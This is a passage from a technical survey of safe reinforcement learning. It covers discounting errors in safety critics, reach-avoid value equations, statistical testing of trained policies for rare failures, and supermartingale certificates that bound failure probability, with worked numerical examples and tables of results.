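The probability of a safe episode is the product of the probabilities of being safe at each step, given that all earlier steps were safe. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, explain why taking logarithms, the usual way to turn a product into a sum, fails here. Each probability depends on how the episode started and what has happened since, so its logarithm can't serve as a reward that depends only on the current state.

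An earlier paper, *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017), compared several costs for avoiding collisions, including approximate sums. Training failed to produce a controller in 4 of 32 runs with a logarithmic cost and in 6 of 32 with the sum of the collision probabilities at each step. The paper kept the product, which performed well and matched the actual goal.

Hoshino and Nakahira get an exact sum by adding the remaining time to the state. The episode ends when the system becomes unsafe or the time runs out. The reward is 1 at the last step if the system is still safe and 0 at all other times, so the undiscounted total is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a failed one. Its expected value is the probability of staying safe for the whole period. For the robot, this probability is 0.91 over 100 steps. Similarly, the expected undiscounted total of Geibel and Wysotzki's single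 cost on entering an error state is the probability of failure. Including the remaining time also lets one critic cover every horizon up to the limit and the policy behave differently when little time is left.

The drawback is that the program learns from a single reward at the end of each episode. Hoshino and Nakahira tested this on a simulated system with two state variables and random disturbances, using a deep Q-network, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. This method alone often failed to find a safe policy, so they added two training terms. One penalises estimates that violate a differential equation for the safety probability, derived from the system's equations of motion. The other fixes the estimates at known values, which are 0 at the edge of the unsafe region and close to 1 for a system well inside the safe region when time runs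 out. With both terms, the program found safe policies from fewer samples.

The method could also estimate safety over 2 units of time from episodes that lasted only 1 or 1.5, with fewer unsafe events during training. Without the differential equation, the estimates became less accurate as the episodes got shorter. The method requires a model of the system's motion and disturbances. It estimates the safety of the best possible controller, which can be much higher than that of the policy in use.

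## Learning methods that reduce the discounting error

Removing the discount requires a way to rule out false solutions, such as a list of the permanently safe states. Several learning methods keep a discount but reduce the error it causes. Some raise γ during training or rely more on observed outcomes. Others divide the discount out afterwards, or apply it to success instead of failure, so that the error overstates the risk.

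### The discounted safety margin equation

Some safety critics learn a margin instead of a cost. The designer supplies a safety signal ℓ that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For a walking robot, ℓ might be −1 when the robot is upright, 0 at the largest acceptable tilt and +1 when it is lying flat. The safety margin value V is the largest ℓ that the system will ever reach from its current state, so a positive V means that failure lies ahead. Without a discount, it satisfies

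V = max(ℓ, V′)

where V′ is the value of the next state. This update is not a contraction, so Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, added a discount:

V = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ max(ℓ, V′)

The discount can give the solution the wrong sign. Suppose ℓ is −1 at every step until a certain failure k steps away, where it becomes +1. Each step back from the failure multiplies the value by γ and subtracts 1 − γ, so

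V = 2γ^k − 1

With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.01 when the failure is 68 steps away and just below zero when it is 69 steps away. When the failure is 69 or more steps away, even a critic that has learned the equation perfectly labels the state safe, although failure is inevitable.

This distance depends on the scale of the signal, so two designers who describe the same failure with different signals can get very different amounts of warning. If the failure barely crosses the limit, with ℓ = +0.1 instead of +1, the value is already negative at 10 steps before the failure. If the system runs close to the limit, at ℓ = −0.1, and then fails with ℓ = +1, the value is still positive at 238 steps before the failure.

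When outcomes are random, V is an average margin, not a probability. If ℓ is +1 in the unsafe state and −1 everywhere else, adding 1 to both sides of the discounted equation and halving them gives the Bellman equation for the discounted failure value v, so V = 2v − 1. For the robot that is equally likely to fail or get home, V is −0.83 at γ = 0.99 and would be 2p − 1 = 0 without the discount. Even without the discount, the sign of V with this ℓ shows only whether failure is more likely than not, so a policy that fails in 40% of episodes has a negative value.

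The solution approaches the true margin as γ approaches 1, so the usual procedure raises γ gradually during training. Starting with a low γ lets the critic learn quickly about imminent failures. In the example with ℓ = −1 and +1, the solution misses failures that are certain to happen if they are 7 or more steps away at γ = 0.9, 69 or more at 0.99, and 693 or more at 0.999. The remaining error depends on the final γ and how long training continues after reaching it.

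Values learned at a lower γ are a poor starting point for predicting late failures. A state 500 steps before a certain failure has a value of −0.99 at γ = 0.99 but +0.21 at γ = 0.999. After γ is raised, the critic has to learn almost from scratch that this state is dangerous, and each update propagates this information back by only one step.

### Looking further ahead in each update

The method in *λ-Reachability* carries the news back faster. To calculate a training target for a state, the program does the following:

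1. It draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. It takes the largest ℓ that the system showed over the next n recorded steps, starting with the current one.
3. With probability δ^n, where δ is slightly below 1, it also includes the critic's own estimate for the state after those n steps, and uses that estimate if it is larger. Otherwise it leaves the estimate out.

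With λ = 0.99, a target covers 100 steps on average, so a single update can carry news of a failure back by 100 steps. The update is also a much stronger contraction. Its factor is the average of δ^n, which is

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

With λ and δ both at 0.99, each update at least halves the largest error, whereas the one-step equation with γ = 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1%.

Leaving out the estimate acts as a discount, because a failure beyond the recorded steps sometimes goes uncounted. The effect is weaker than that of an ordinary discount, since a failure within the recorded steps always counts in full. In the example with a certain failure k steps away, the solution with λ = δ = 0.99 is

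V = 2 × 0.99^k × (1 + 0.01k) − 1

This is negative from 167 steps away, compared with 69 for the one-step equation. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted margin for any δ. But recorded runs are finite and the program caps n at 200 steps, so some of the error remains.

The paper tests the method on critics for a simulated humanoid robot that can already walk. Something disturbs the robot at the start of each episode, and the critic predicts whether it will fall. One measure is the time from the critic's first alarm to the fall, divided by the time from the start of the episode to the fall. Another is the share of doomed states that the critic labels safe. The table shows the results on flat ground beside the distance at which the exact solution in the example starts to miss a failure that is certain to happen. That distance ignores the cap on n.

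| Method | Exact solution misses certain failure from | Share of possible warning time | Doomed states labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted baseline, γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99 | 69 steps | 22.05% | 49.31% |
| λ = 0, δ = 0.99 | 69 steps | 26.39% | 47.42% |
| λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 70 steps | 56.52% | 31.91% |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 | 70 steps | 82.47% | 17.54% |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.9 | 79 steps | 94.56% | 7.76% |
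| λ = 0.95, δ = 0.99 | 90 steps | 99.97% | 0.38% |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 | 167 steps | 99.98% | 0.21% |

A critic that flagged every state would score perfectly on both measures, but its margins would be wrong. With λ = δ = 0.99, the mean squared error of the margin was 0.09, compared with 1.04 for the baseline.

Most of the improvement seems to come from faster learning rather than a smaller discounting error. In the example, the first four methods in the table have nearly identical exact solutions, but their share of the warning time ranges from 22% to 82%. Results improve as the targets rely more on recorded steps.

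The training schedule suggests why one-step targets did so badly. To keep learning stable, the program calculates targets with a slowly changing copy of the network. In simulation, the copy moved 5% of the way towards the current network every 10 training steps, so the 2,000 training steps amounted to about ten full replacements. With one-step targets, each replacement spreads information about a failure back by roughly one step. A neural network also generalises between similar states, which speeds this up, but the baseline probably had too little training to reach even the limit set by its discount.

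*λ-Reachability* describes the variant with λ = 0 as the one-step equation with γ = 1. But with δ = 0.99, leaving out the critic's estimate 1% of the time has exactly the same effect as a discount of 0.99. That variant's poor result therefore doesn't show what would happen without a discount.

The method with λ = δ = 0.99 still achieved 98% of the possible warning time on rough ground and 99% with balls flying at the robot. It labelled about 6% of doomed states safe, compared with about 60% for the baseline. These figures come from a single training run for each method. The labels also assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe, so the tests exclude later failures, where discounting causes the most error.

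The results on a physical robot were weaker. The experimenters trained the critics in simulation, then applied them to recordings of a real humanoid being pushed or having balls thrown at it. The table gives the share of the possible warning time, then the share of doomed states labelled safe.

| Method | Pushed on flat ground | Balls thrown at the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted baseline | 62%, 45% | 14%, 72% |
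| λ = 0 | 74%, 32% | 41%, 54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84%, 19% | 49%, 48% |
| λ = 0.99 | 81%, 20% | 74%, 31% |
| Trained on complete episodes | 84%, 20% | 80%, 23% |

A long look-ahead no longer helped when the robot was pushed. The paper suggests this is because the critic relied on noisy sensors in the robot's body, whereas in the ball tests a motion capture system tracked the balls, whose flight is easy to predict. In these tests, only the new method had three extra terms in its training objective, one of which directly trained the critic to tell safe states from unsafe ones. These terms probably explain much of the gap between the baseline and the variant with λ = 0, since both solve the same equation.

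The critic in the last row was trained on the largest ℓ in the rest of each episode, without using its own estimates or a discount. It matched or beat the new method in most tests. This simpler approach avoids the discounting error entirely when complete episodes are available and failures occur before they end.

### Dividing out the timing factor

Pan and colleagues correct the discounted probability of success by dividing it by the timing factor of successful runs, which they call a compensation factor. A separate neural network learns this factor for every state. After a run that reaches the target safely at step T, the program trains the network to output γ^(T−t) for the state at step t. It does not train the network on unsuccessful runs. The factor has no Bellman equation of its own, so the network needs complete successful runs to learn from.

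Dividing the discounted value by the exact factor would give the exact probability of success, but dividing by an estimated factor can give a result that is too high. For the robot, the discounted value of getting home is 0.083 at γ = 0.99 and the true factor is 0.165, which gives the correct probability of 0.5. If the network estimated the factor at 0.12, the result would be 0.69. Pan and colleagues therefore use the corrected figure as a training signal and not as a lower bound.

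Cutting runs short biases the correction in the other direction, because the network is then trained only on the early successes. If every run of the robot ended after 100 steps, the average discount among the recorded arrivals would be 0.64, and the corrected probability would be only 0.13 instead of 0.5. An underestimate like this is cautious for success, but the same underestimate of the probability of failure would make the policy look much safer than it is.

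The FrozenLake comparison described earlier used a simple equation that gives 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for a failure. For their robot control tasks, Pan and colleagues use a different equation:

V = max(h, min(g, γ × E[V′]))

The signal h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, for some positive number M. The signal g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere. When V is negative, −V/M is a lower bound on the probability of success. But failures cancel out successes in this equation. The robot is equally likely to fail or get home at each step, so V is 0, even after dividing by the timing factor, and gives no useful lower bound on the true probability of success, which is 0.5.

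This equation has the advantage that g can vary with the distance to the target, so the learner gets information before it has ever reached the target. In four simulated control tasks with the same amount of training, policies trained with this equation reached the target in 78–94% of runs, compared with 32–47% for the simple equation. Both versions used the timing factor. In a separate comparison, the correction lowered the cost of completing the tasks while keeping success rates high, because an estimate that is too low makes the learner incur extra cost for certainty it doesn't need.

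These experiments are weak evidence that the corrected probability is accurate. The policies comfortably exceeded the required success probability of 0.5, so a large error in the estimate could have gone unnoticed.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

For temporal-logic tasks, *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023), by Voloshin and colleagues, discounts the reward for each visit to an accepting state according to the number of earlier visits, not the number of steps. This is the translation with two discount factors that Xuan and colleagues analysed, with the factor outside the accepting states set to 1.

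Suppose a delivery robot must keep returning to its charger forever, and each round takes 1,000 steps. With an ordinary discount of 0.99, the second return has 0.00004 times the weight of the first. With eventual discounting, the second return has 0.99 times the weight of the first, however long the round takes.

The remaining error now depends on the number of returns. If we scale the total so that endless returns score 1, a robot that breaks down after m returns scores 1 − γ^m. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.05 after 5 returns and 0.99 after 500, although both runs fail the task. A robot that breaks down after many returns therefore still looks much safer than it is.

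### Discounting success

When the discount applies to a single safe arrival, it makes success look less likely than it is. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same is true of margins. Let m be a signal that is negative inside the target and positive outside, and let ℓ be the safety signal as before. Their discounted equation is

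V = (1 − γ) max(m, ℓ) + γ max(ℓ, min(m, V′))

where V′ is the value after the best available action. A value of zero or below means that the system can reach the target safely.

This label can't be wrong if the critic has learned the equation exactly. If the system fails before it arrives, V is positive at the failure because ℓ is. At every earlier step m is also positive, so the equation averages positive numbers and V is positive at those steps too. If the system never arrives, m is positive at every step and V is again positive.

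The equation can label a good state bad. Suppose a safe arrival is certain in k steps, m is +1 until the arrival and then becomes −1, and ℓ is always −1. Then V = 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the state is wrongly labelled bad if the arrival is 69 or more steps away. The equation of Fisac and colleagues starts to miss failures at the same distance, which is the opposite error. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states labelled good approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

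*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* bases a complete control method on a discounted arrival value. The designer first finds a small base set of states, such as driving at a steady speed near the centre of a lane, and proves that a simple controller can keep the system there forever. A backup policy then learns to bring the system into the base set from other states without leaving the safe region. Its reward for a safe arrival after N steps is β^N, where β is the discount factor.

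The discount helps here because the method counts only recoveries that finish within a fixed time. A policy that maximises β^N takes the quickest safe route, so it can recover from more states within that time.

In the second stage, another policy learns the actual task. Before each of its actions takes effect, a program simulates the backup policy from the current state and changes the action only as much as needed to keep a safe recovery available. The guarantee comes from this check and the proof for the base set, so it holds even if the learned value is inaccurate. A badly trained backup policy only restricts the task policy's actions more.

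The guarantee requires a known deterministic model of the system, or a simulator that allows the same calculations. The system must also start in a state from which the backup policy can recover, and the controller must act often enough that the system does not enter an unsafe state between decisions. Under these assumptions the failure probability is exactly 0, so the method does not have to estimate it.

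Two simulated tests used reference paths that leave the safe region, so the policies had to follow them as closely as safety allowed. A wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while tracking a path that weaved 2.5 metres to each side. A drone had to stay below 3 metres while tracking a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres. The table compares the learned backup policy with a hand-designed one.

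| Measure | Hand-designed backup | Learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: share of tested states with a safe recovery | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle: sideways tracking error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Drone: share of relevant states with a safe recovery | 60% | 84% |
| Drone: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

Both versions were safe in all 10,000 test episodes of each task. A standard method that adjusts a penalty weight during training was safe in 30% of the vehicle episodes and 59% of the drone episodes.

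Another test confirms that the safety comes from the check on each action. When the experimenters removed the check from the trained drone policy, none of the episodes were safe. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse, because the policy had not learned to work within the check's limits.

### Bounds from two discounted critics

An arrival value can also give an upper bound on the eventual failure probability p, which a discounted failure critic does not. Suppose one critic learns a policy's discounted failure value v, and another learns the discounted value w of safely reaching a set of states that the same policy never leaves and where it can't fail. Both critics work when outcomes are random.

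Discounting can only reduce each value, so the policy fails with probability at least v and arrives safely with probability at least w. An episode that arrives safely never fails, so

v ≤ p ≤ 1 − w

The robot is equally likely to fail or get home, and at the same speed, so v and w are equal.

| γ | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
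| 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.9999 | 0.476 | 0.524 |

The gap between the bounds is the probability that the random stop comes before the robot fails or gets home. Haddad and Monmege's two calculations leave a similar gap, but they stop after a fixed number of steps rather than at random. The bounds here allow a failure probability anywhere from 0.083 to 0.917, so the failure critic's 0.083 alone could mislead a designer into thinking the robot is fairly safe.

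Combining the two values into a single estimate, v/(v + w), can give a large error when failures and arrivals follow different timing. For the robot, they follow the same timing, and the estimate is exactly 0.5. But suppose a policy fails at step 500 in 30% of episodes and gets home at step 100 in the rest. With γ = 0.99, v is 0.002 and w is 0.256, so the estimate is below 0.01, while the true value is 0.3. The bounds of 0.002 and 0.744 still contain the true value.

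The upper bound is useful only if the policy arrives quickly compared with the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A policy that always arrives safely at step 100 has a failure probability of 0, but its upper bound is 0.63 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

The designer must also know some permanently safe states that the policy reaches. If a robot patrols a building forever and never parks, w is 0 and the upper bound is 1, even if the robot never fails. Both critics must evaluate the policy in use. The arrival value of a backup policy bounds that policy's failure probability, but not that of a task policy that never uses the backup.

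Either bound can be wrong when the critic is learned. If a policy's true w is 0.90 but the critic estimates it as 0.97, the upper bound on p falls from 0.10 to 0.03. A policy that fails in 8% of episodes would then pass a limit of 5%.

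## Measuring and bounding the failure probability of a trained policy

A learned critic can be wrong without any visible sign of error, so a designer needs a check on the finished policy that doesn't depend on a critic. The simplest check is to run the policy many times and count the episodes that fail. The count is undiscounted, so a failure at step 900 adds as much to it as a failure at step 9. But every test episode has to end, so the count estimates a finite-horizon failure probability and misses failures that would come later. Rare failures are also hard to measure this way.

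### Counting failed episodes

If 15 of 300 episodes fail, the estimated failure probability is 5%. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

If no episode fails, the estimate is 0, but the policy may still be able to fail. A policy that fails with probability q gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

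q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. After 300 clean episodes, the bound is about 1%, because a policy that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, that they start under the same conditions as real use, and that the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose an engineer tests 50 policies for 150 episodes each and keeps one that never failed. For a single policy, 150 episodes without a failure give a bound of 2%. But if each of the 50 policies fails in 2.5% of episodes, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them gets through its test without failing. The engineer can avoid this error by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes.

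Measuring the failure rate of a very safe policy takes many episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, one failure occurs about every 2,800 episodes on average. Getting the standard error down to about 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures, or 280,000 episodes. A test of 50 episodes on the physical robot would have a 98% chance of showing no failures, and the resulting upper bound of 5.8% would be about 160 times the reported rate.

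### Bayesian model checking

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses Bayesian model checking to test whether a policy meets a required success probability, stopping as soon as the answer is clear. The method starts by treating every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s safe episodes and f failed ones, the success probability has a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The confidence that the policy meets the requirement is the share of this distribution above the required probability. The method accepts the policy when this confidence reaches a chosen level, and rejects it when the confidence that the policy misses the requirement reaches that level.

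When no failures occur, the result is almost the same as before. After 300 episodes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%.

In one of Belzner and Wirsing's tests, an agent had to follow a moving particle without coming too close to it more than a set number of times. The agent had to succeed in 85% of 50-step episodes, with 98% confidence, which can be established with only 24 episodes if none fail. During training, the program gave more weight to reward when confidence was high and more to safety when it was low. Because these confidence estimates combined results from many versions of the policy, Belzner and Wirsing also froze the policy after every 1,000 training episodes and tested it separately. Confidence in the frozen policies rose over training, although some could still miss the requirement because staying close to the particle earned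 more reward.

The 98% is an average over the program's prior distribution of success probabilities, and it doesn't hold for each policy separately. A policy that succeeds in 84.9% of episodes should be rejected, but it has a 2% chance of starting with 24 successes and being accepted at once. Because the program checks the confidence after every episode, the policy could also be accepted later, so its total chance of being wrongly accepted is above 2%.

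### Searching for rare failures

Tests find rare failures faster if they concentrate on the situations where failure is most likely. To identify these situations, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict, without a discount, the probability that an agent fails from a given starting condition. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. These data were already available from the agent's training, so they did not have to collect more.

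To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, where hitting a wall was a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table shows the median results for five agents in each task.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor |
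|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find one failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

When a test chooses dangerous starts more often than they occur in use, the estimate of the failure probability has to correct for this, using a method called importance sampling. Each failed episode counts as the normal probability of its start divided by that start's probability in the test, each safe episode counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all episodes. Uesato and colleagues choose starts in proportion to their normal probability times the square root of their predicted risk, which gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are exact. Relative to its normal frequency, a start with a predicted risk of 0.01 therefore appears ten times as often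 as one with a predicted risk of 0.0001, but a failure there counts a tenth as much.

This method needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability in 95% of attempts. Random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000, respectively. When 50 versions of the humanoid agent were compared, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so those 36 could not be ranked against each other.

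The method depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If the predictor misses a new kind of failure, the program seldom tests the starting conditions that cause it, and most estimates come out too low. When the program does find such a failure, the failure's large weight makes the estimate far too high. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures.

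Several papers from 2026 use a similar protection, drawing some test cases from the original distribution to limit how large a weight can be. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the failure probability with high confidence. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies one to language models with very low error rates, using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the test towards regions where failures have occurred. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out this method for their humanoid because it would have needed too many failures to get started. It works better when failures are concentrated in a few regions, as they were in the language model tests.

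In these methods, the tester chooses the situation, but a language model can also fail by chance on a fixed prompt because it picks each word at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights to make the event more common, then corrects for the change. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular tokens, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model, the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth in 95% of attempts. The largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and the outputs had a fixed length.

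### Failures after the test ends

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed but not how long each one must last. For the robot that is equally likely to fail or get home, the estimated failure probability is 0.09 if episodes stop at 100 steps and 0.43 if they stop at 1,000, while the eventual probability is 0.5. Running more 100-step episodes makes the 0.09 estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.5.

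If home is permanently safe, episodes that end there can't fail later, so counting them during the test also gives an estimate of the upper bound from interval iteration, which is 0.91 after 100 steps.

A critic that treats time-outs as safe endings has the same limit, and its error grows as the policy improves. Suppose training episodes last at most 1,000 steps and the hazard rate is constant, so the policy is certain to fail eventually. The critic learns a failure probability of 0.63 if the hazard rate is 0.001 per step, but only 0.095 if it is 0.0001. A safer policy reaches the time limit more often, so the critic wrongly assigns a final value of zero to more of its episodes.

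Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this treatment of time-outs as a common mistake. When they used the critic's estimate at time-outs instead, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from the same change, especially in two tasks where episodes often reach the time limit. Both papers measured task performance, not the accuracy of a failure probability.

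Pardo and colleagues also trained the hopping robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, with the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in what they call a "photo finish". These episodes would count as safe in a 300-step test, although the robot would generally fall if the simulation continued.

### What extrapolation assumes

To predict failures beyond the end of a test, an engineer has to assume something about the hazard rate, most simply that it stays constant. If a policy completes 300 episodes of 1,000 steps each without failing, those 300,000 steps give an upper bound on the hazard rate of about 0.00001 per step with 95% confidence. The table shows what this bound implies for longer use.

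| Steps of use | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

The same test that gives a bound of 1% for one episode therefore gives almost no information about a million steps. If the hazard rises, even the figures in the table are too low. The policy with the overheating motor never fails before step 500, so a test that stops at step 400 would never record a failure, although the policy fails in 30% of longer episodes.

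Bounding the probability of ever failing requires the hazard to fall quickly enough. Suppose a test shows that the chance of failing in the first 1,000 steps is at most 1%, and the engineer knows that the chance in each later block of 1,000 steps is at most half the chance in the block before. The total is then at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. Every term after the first comes from the halving assumption rather than the test.

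### Why no finite test settles "ever"

Suppose two policies each run for a million steps without failing. One can never fail, so p = 0, while the other has a hazard rate of one in a billion at every step, so p = 1. The second policy had a 99.9% chance of finishing the test without failing, so we can't tell from the test which policy we have. A longer test has the same problem, because a smaller hazard rate would be just as hard to detect.

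*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a similar result for learning. It concerns algorithms that must guarantee, after a limited number of observed steps, that they have probably found a policy close to the best one. For objectives in linear temporal logic, an algorithm can guarantee this in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether an episode has succeeded. The objective "never enter an unsafe state" does not meet this condition, unlike a bounded version such as "stay safe for 100 steps".

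The proof uses two environments that differ only in what two actions do. In each environment, one action leads to a good state with probability q per step, the other leads to a bad state with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The second environment swaps the two actions. Until the learner sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action is good. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

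N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − q)

observed steps. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 steps if q is 0.001 and 2.3 million if q is one in a million. No fixed number is enough for every q. Tests of existing algorithms showed the same pattern, with the required number of samples rising steeply as q fell.

A learner can estimate a discounted value accurately from limited data only because very small hazards barely affect it. For the two policies with no recorded failures, the discounted values at γ = 0.99 are 0 and about 0.0000001.

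Extra knowledge about the environment can restore a guarantee. One option that Yang and colleagues mention is knowing a minimum for every nonzero transition probability. If that minimum is 0.001, trying an action in a state about 3,000 times without seeing a particular transition is enough to rule that transition out with 95% confidence. Another option is knowing how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Some algorithms instead return a policy with the best error bound they could achieve, which may be 1 and therefore worthless.

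### Certificates for all time

With a model of the system, a proof can replace the unlimited test. The proof uses a *certificate*, a function B that gives a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state, the average value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

The probability that a policy starting from state s₀ ever enters an unsafe state is at most B(s₀) if B is a function of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next under the policy. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale.

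To see why, follow B along an episode and freeze its value if the system enters an unsafe state. The average of this frozen quantity never rises, so after n steps it is at most B(s₀). It is at least 1 in every episode that has failed by then and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least the fraction of failed episodes:

P(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[frozen value of B after n steps] ≤ B(s₀)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds however long the system runs. The bound is a form of Ville's inequality, which *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses as the basis for its account of such certificates.

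For the robot, let B be 1 in the unsafe state, 0 at home and 0.6 on the starting spot. The average after one step from the spot is 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.6 = 0.5998, which is below 0.6, so the failure probability is at most 0.6. If B is 0.4 on the spot instead, the average after one step is 0.4002, which is above 0.4, so the proof fails. The lowest value that works is 0.5, the true failure probability.

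False solutions of the undiscounted equation are harmless here because an upper bound requires only an inequality. The one with 0.3 at home and 0.65 on the spot meets all three conditions, so it is a valid certificate with a loose bound. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) obtains its conditions by relaxing Bellman equations into inequalities, and proves that they are necessary as well as sufficient. The true failure probability is itself a certificate, but it can jump between neighbouring states, whereas polynomials and ordinary neural networks are continuous. For tasks where the system must reach a target safely, *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) develops conditions for continuous functions and a way to search for polynomials that meet them.

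No certificate can give a useful bound when failure is certain. Cao and colleagues give the example of a system that must stay in a bounded region despite random disturbances of unlimited size. It will eventually leave the region, so every certificate has an initial value of at least 1. The system may still have a good chance of reaching a target before it leaves. To bound that chance, the third condition needs to hold only until arrival, provided the system can't run forever without arriving or failing. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting bound is at least as good as one that also requires safety after arrival.

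### Learning a certificate

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network as a certificate for reaching a target safely. The certificate's value is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/δ in unsafe states, where δ is the failure probability the designer accepts. For δ = 0.1, the value would have to grow at least tenfold for the system to fail. The value must also fall by a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the target, so the system doesn't wander forever.

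A second program checks the network on a grid of states. At each grid point, it requires the average value to fall by more than a margin that depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly the functions involved can change. The margin guarantees that the value also falls between the grid points. If the check fails at any point, the program adds that point to the training data and retrains the certificate and the policy on a finer grid.

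The table shows the highest success probability that the method could prove in three simulated tasks. It also shows what happened when the starting policy had received only a fifth as much training.

| Task | Well-trained starting policy, adjusted with the certificate | Briefly trained policy, kept fixed | Briefly trained policy, adjusted with the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | No proof | 96.7% |
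| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | No proof | No proof |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | No proof | 80.9% |

A policy may still be safe if the program finds no proof, since the program may have run out of time. The results suggest that training a policy and its proof together is easier than proving something about an existing policy. The method also requires a known model of the system and its disturbances, and it assumes that the system never leaves the modelled set of states. The size of the grid is another obstacle. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points, but a six-dimensional grid has a trillion.

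### Why a discounted critic is not a certificate

An accurate discounted failure critic v is never negative, is 1 in unsafe states, and is often small at the start. But it breaks the third condition, that its average value must not rise at the next step, in every safe state from which failure is possible. In a safe state, the Bellman equation sets v equal to γ times its average value at the next step, so that average is v/γ, which is higher than v whenever v is positive. For the robot with γ = 0.99, v is 0.0826 on the starting spot, and its average one step later is 0.0835.

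If the average can grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step, the proof gives only the earlier, weak bound of v/γ^n on the probability of failure within n steps. For the robot, this bound is 0.23 after 100 steps, while the true probability is 0.09. From step 249 onwards, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

If the policy never leaves the target and can't fail there, 1 − w is a certificate, where w is the discounted value of arriving safely. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in the target. Before arrival, w rises on average by a factor of 1/γ, so 1 − w falls on average. Therefore 1 − w meets all three conditions, which gives another proof of the upper bound p ≤ 1 − w.

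These results assume exact values. For a learned critic, we would have to verify that the third condition holds in every state. Small violations add up over time. If B can rise by at most c per step on average, the probability of failing within n steps is at most B(s₀) + cn. For a network with B(s₀) = 0.02 and c = 0.0001, this bound is 0.12 for 1,000 steps, but it reaches 1 at 9,800 steps and is uninformative for longer use.

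## Choosing the safety objective

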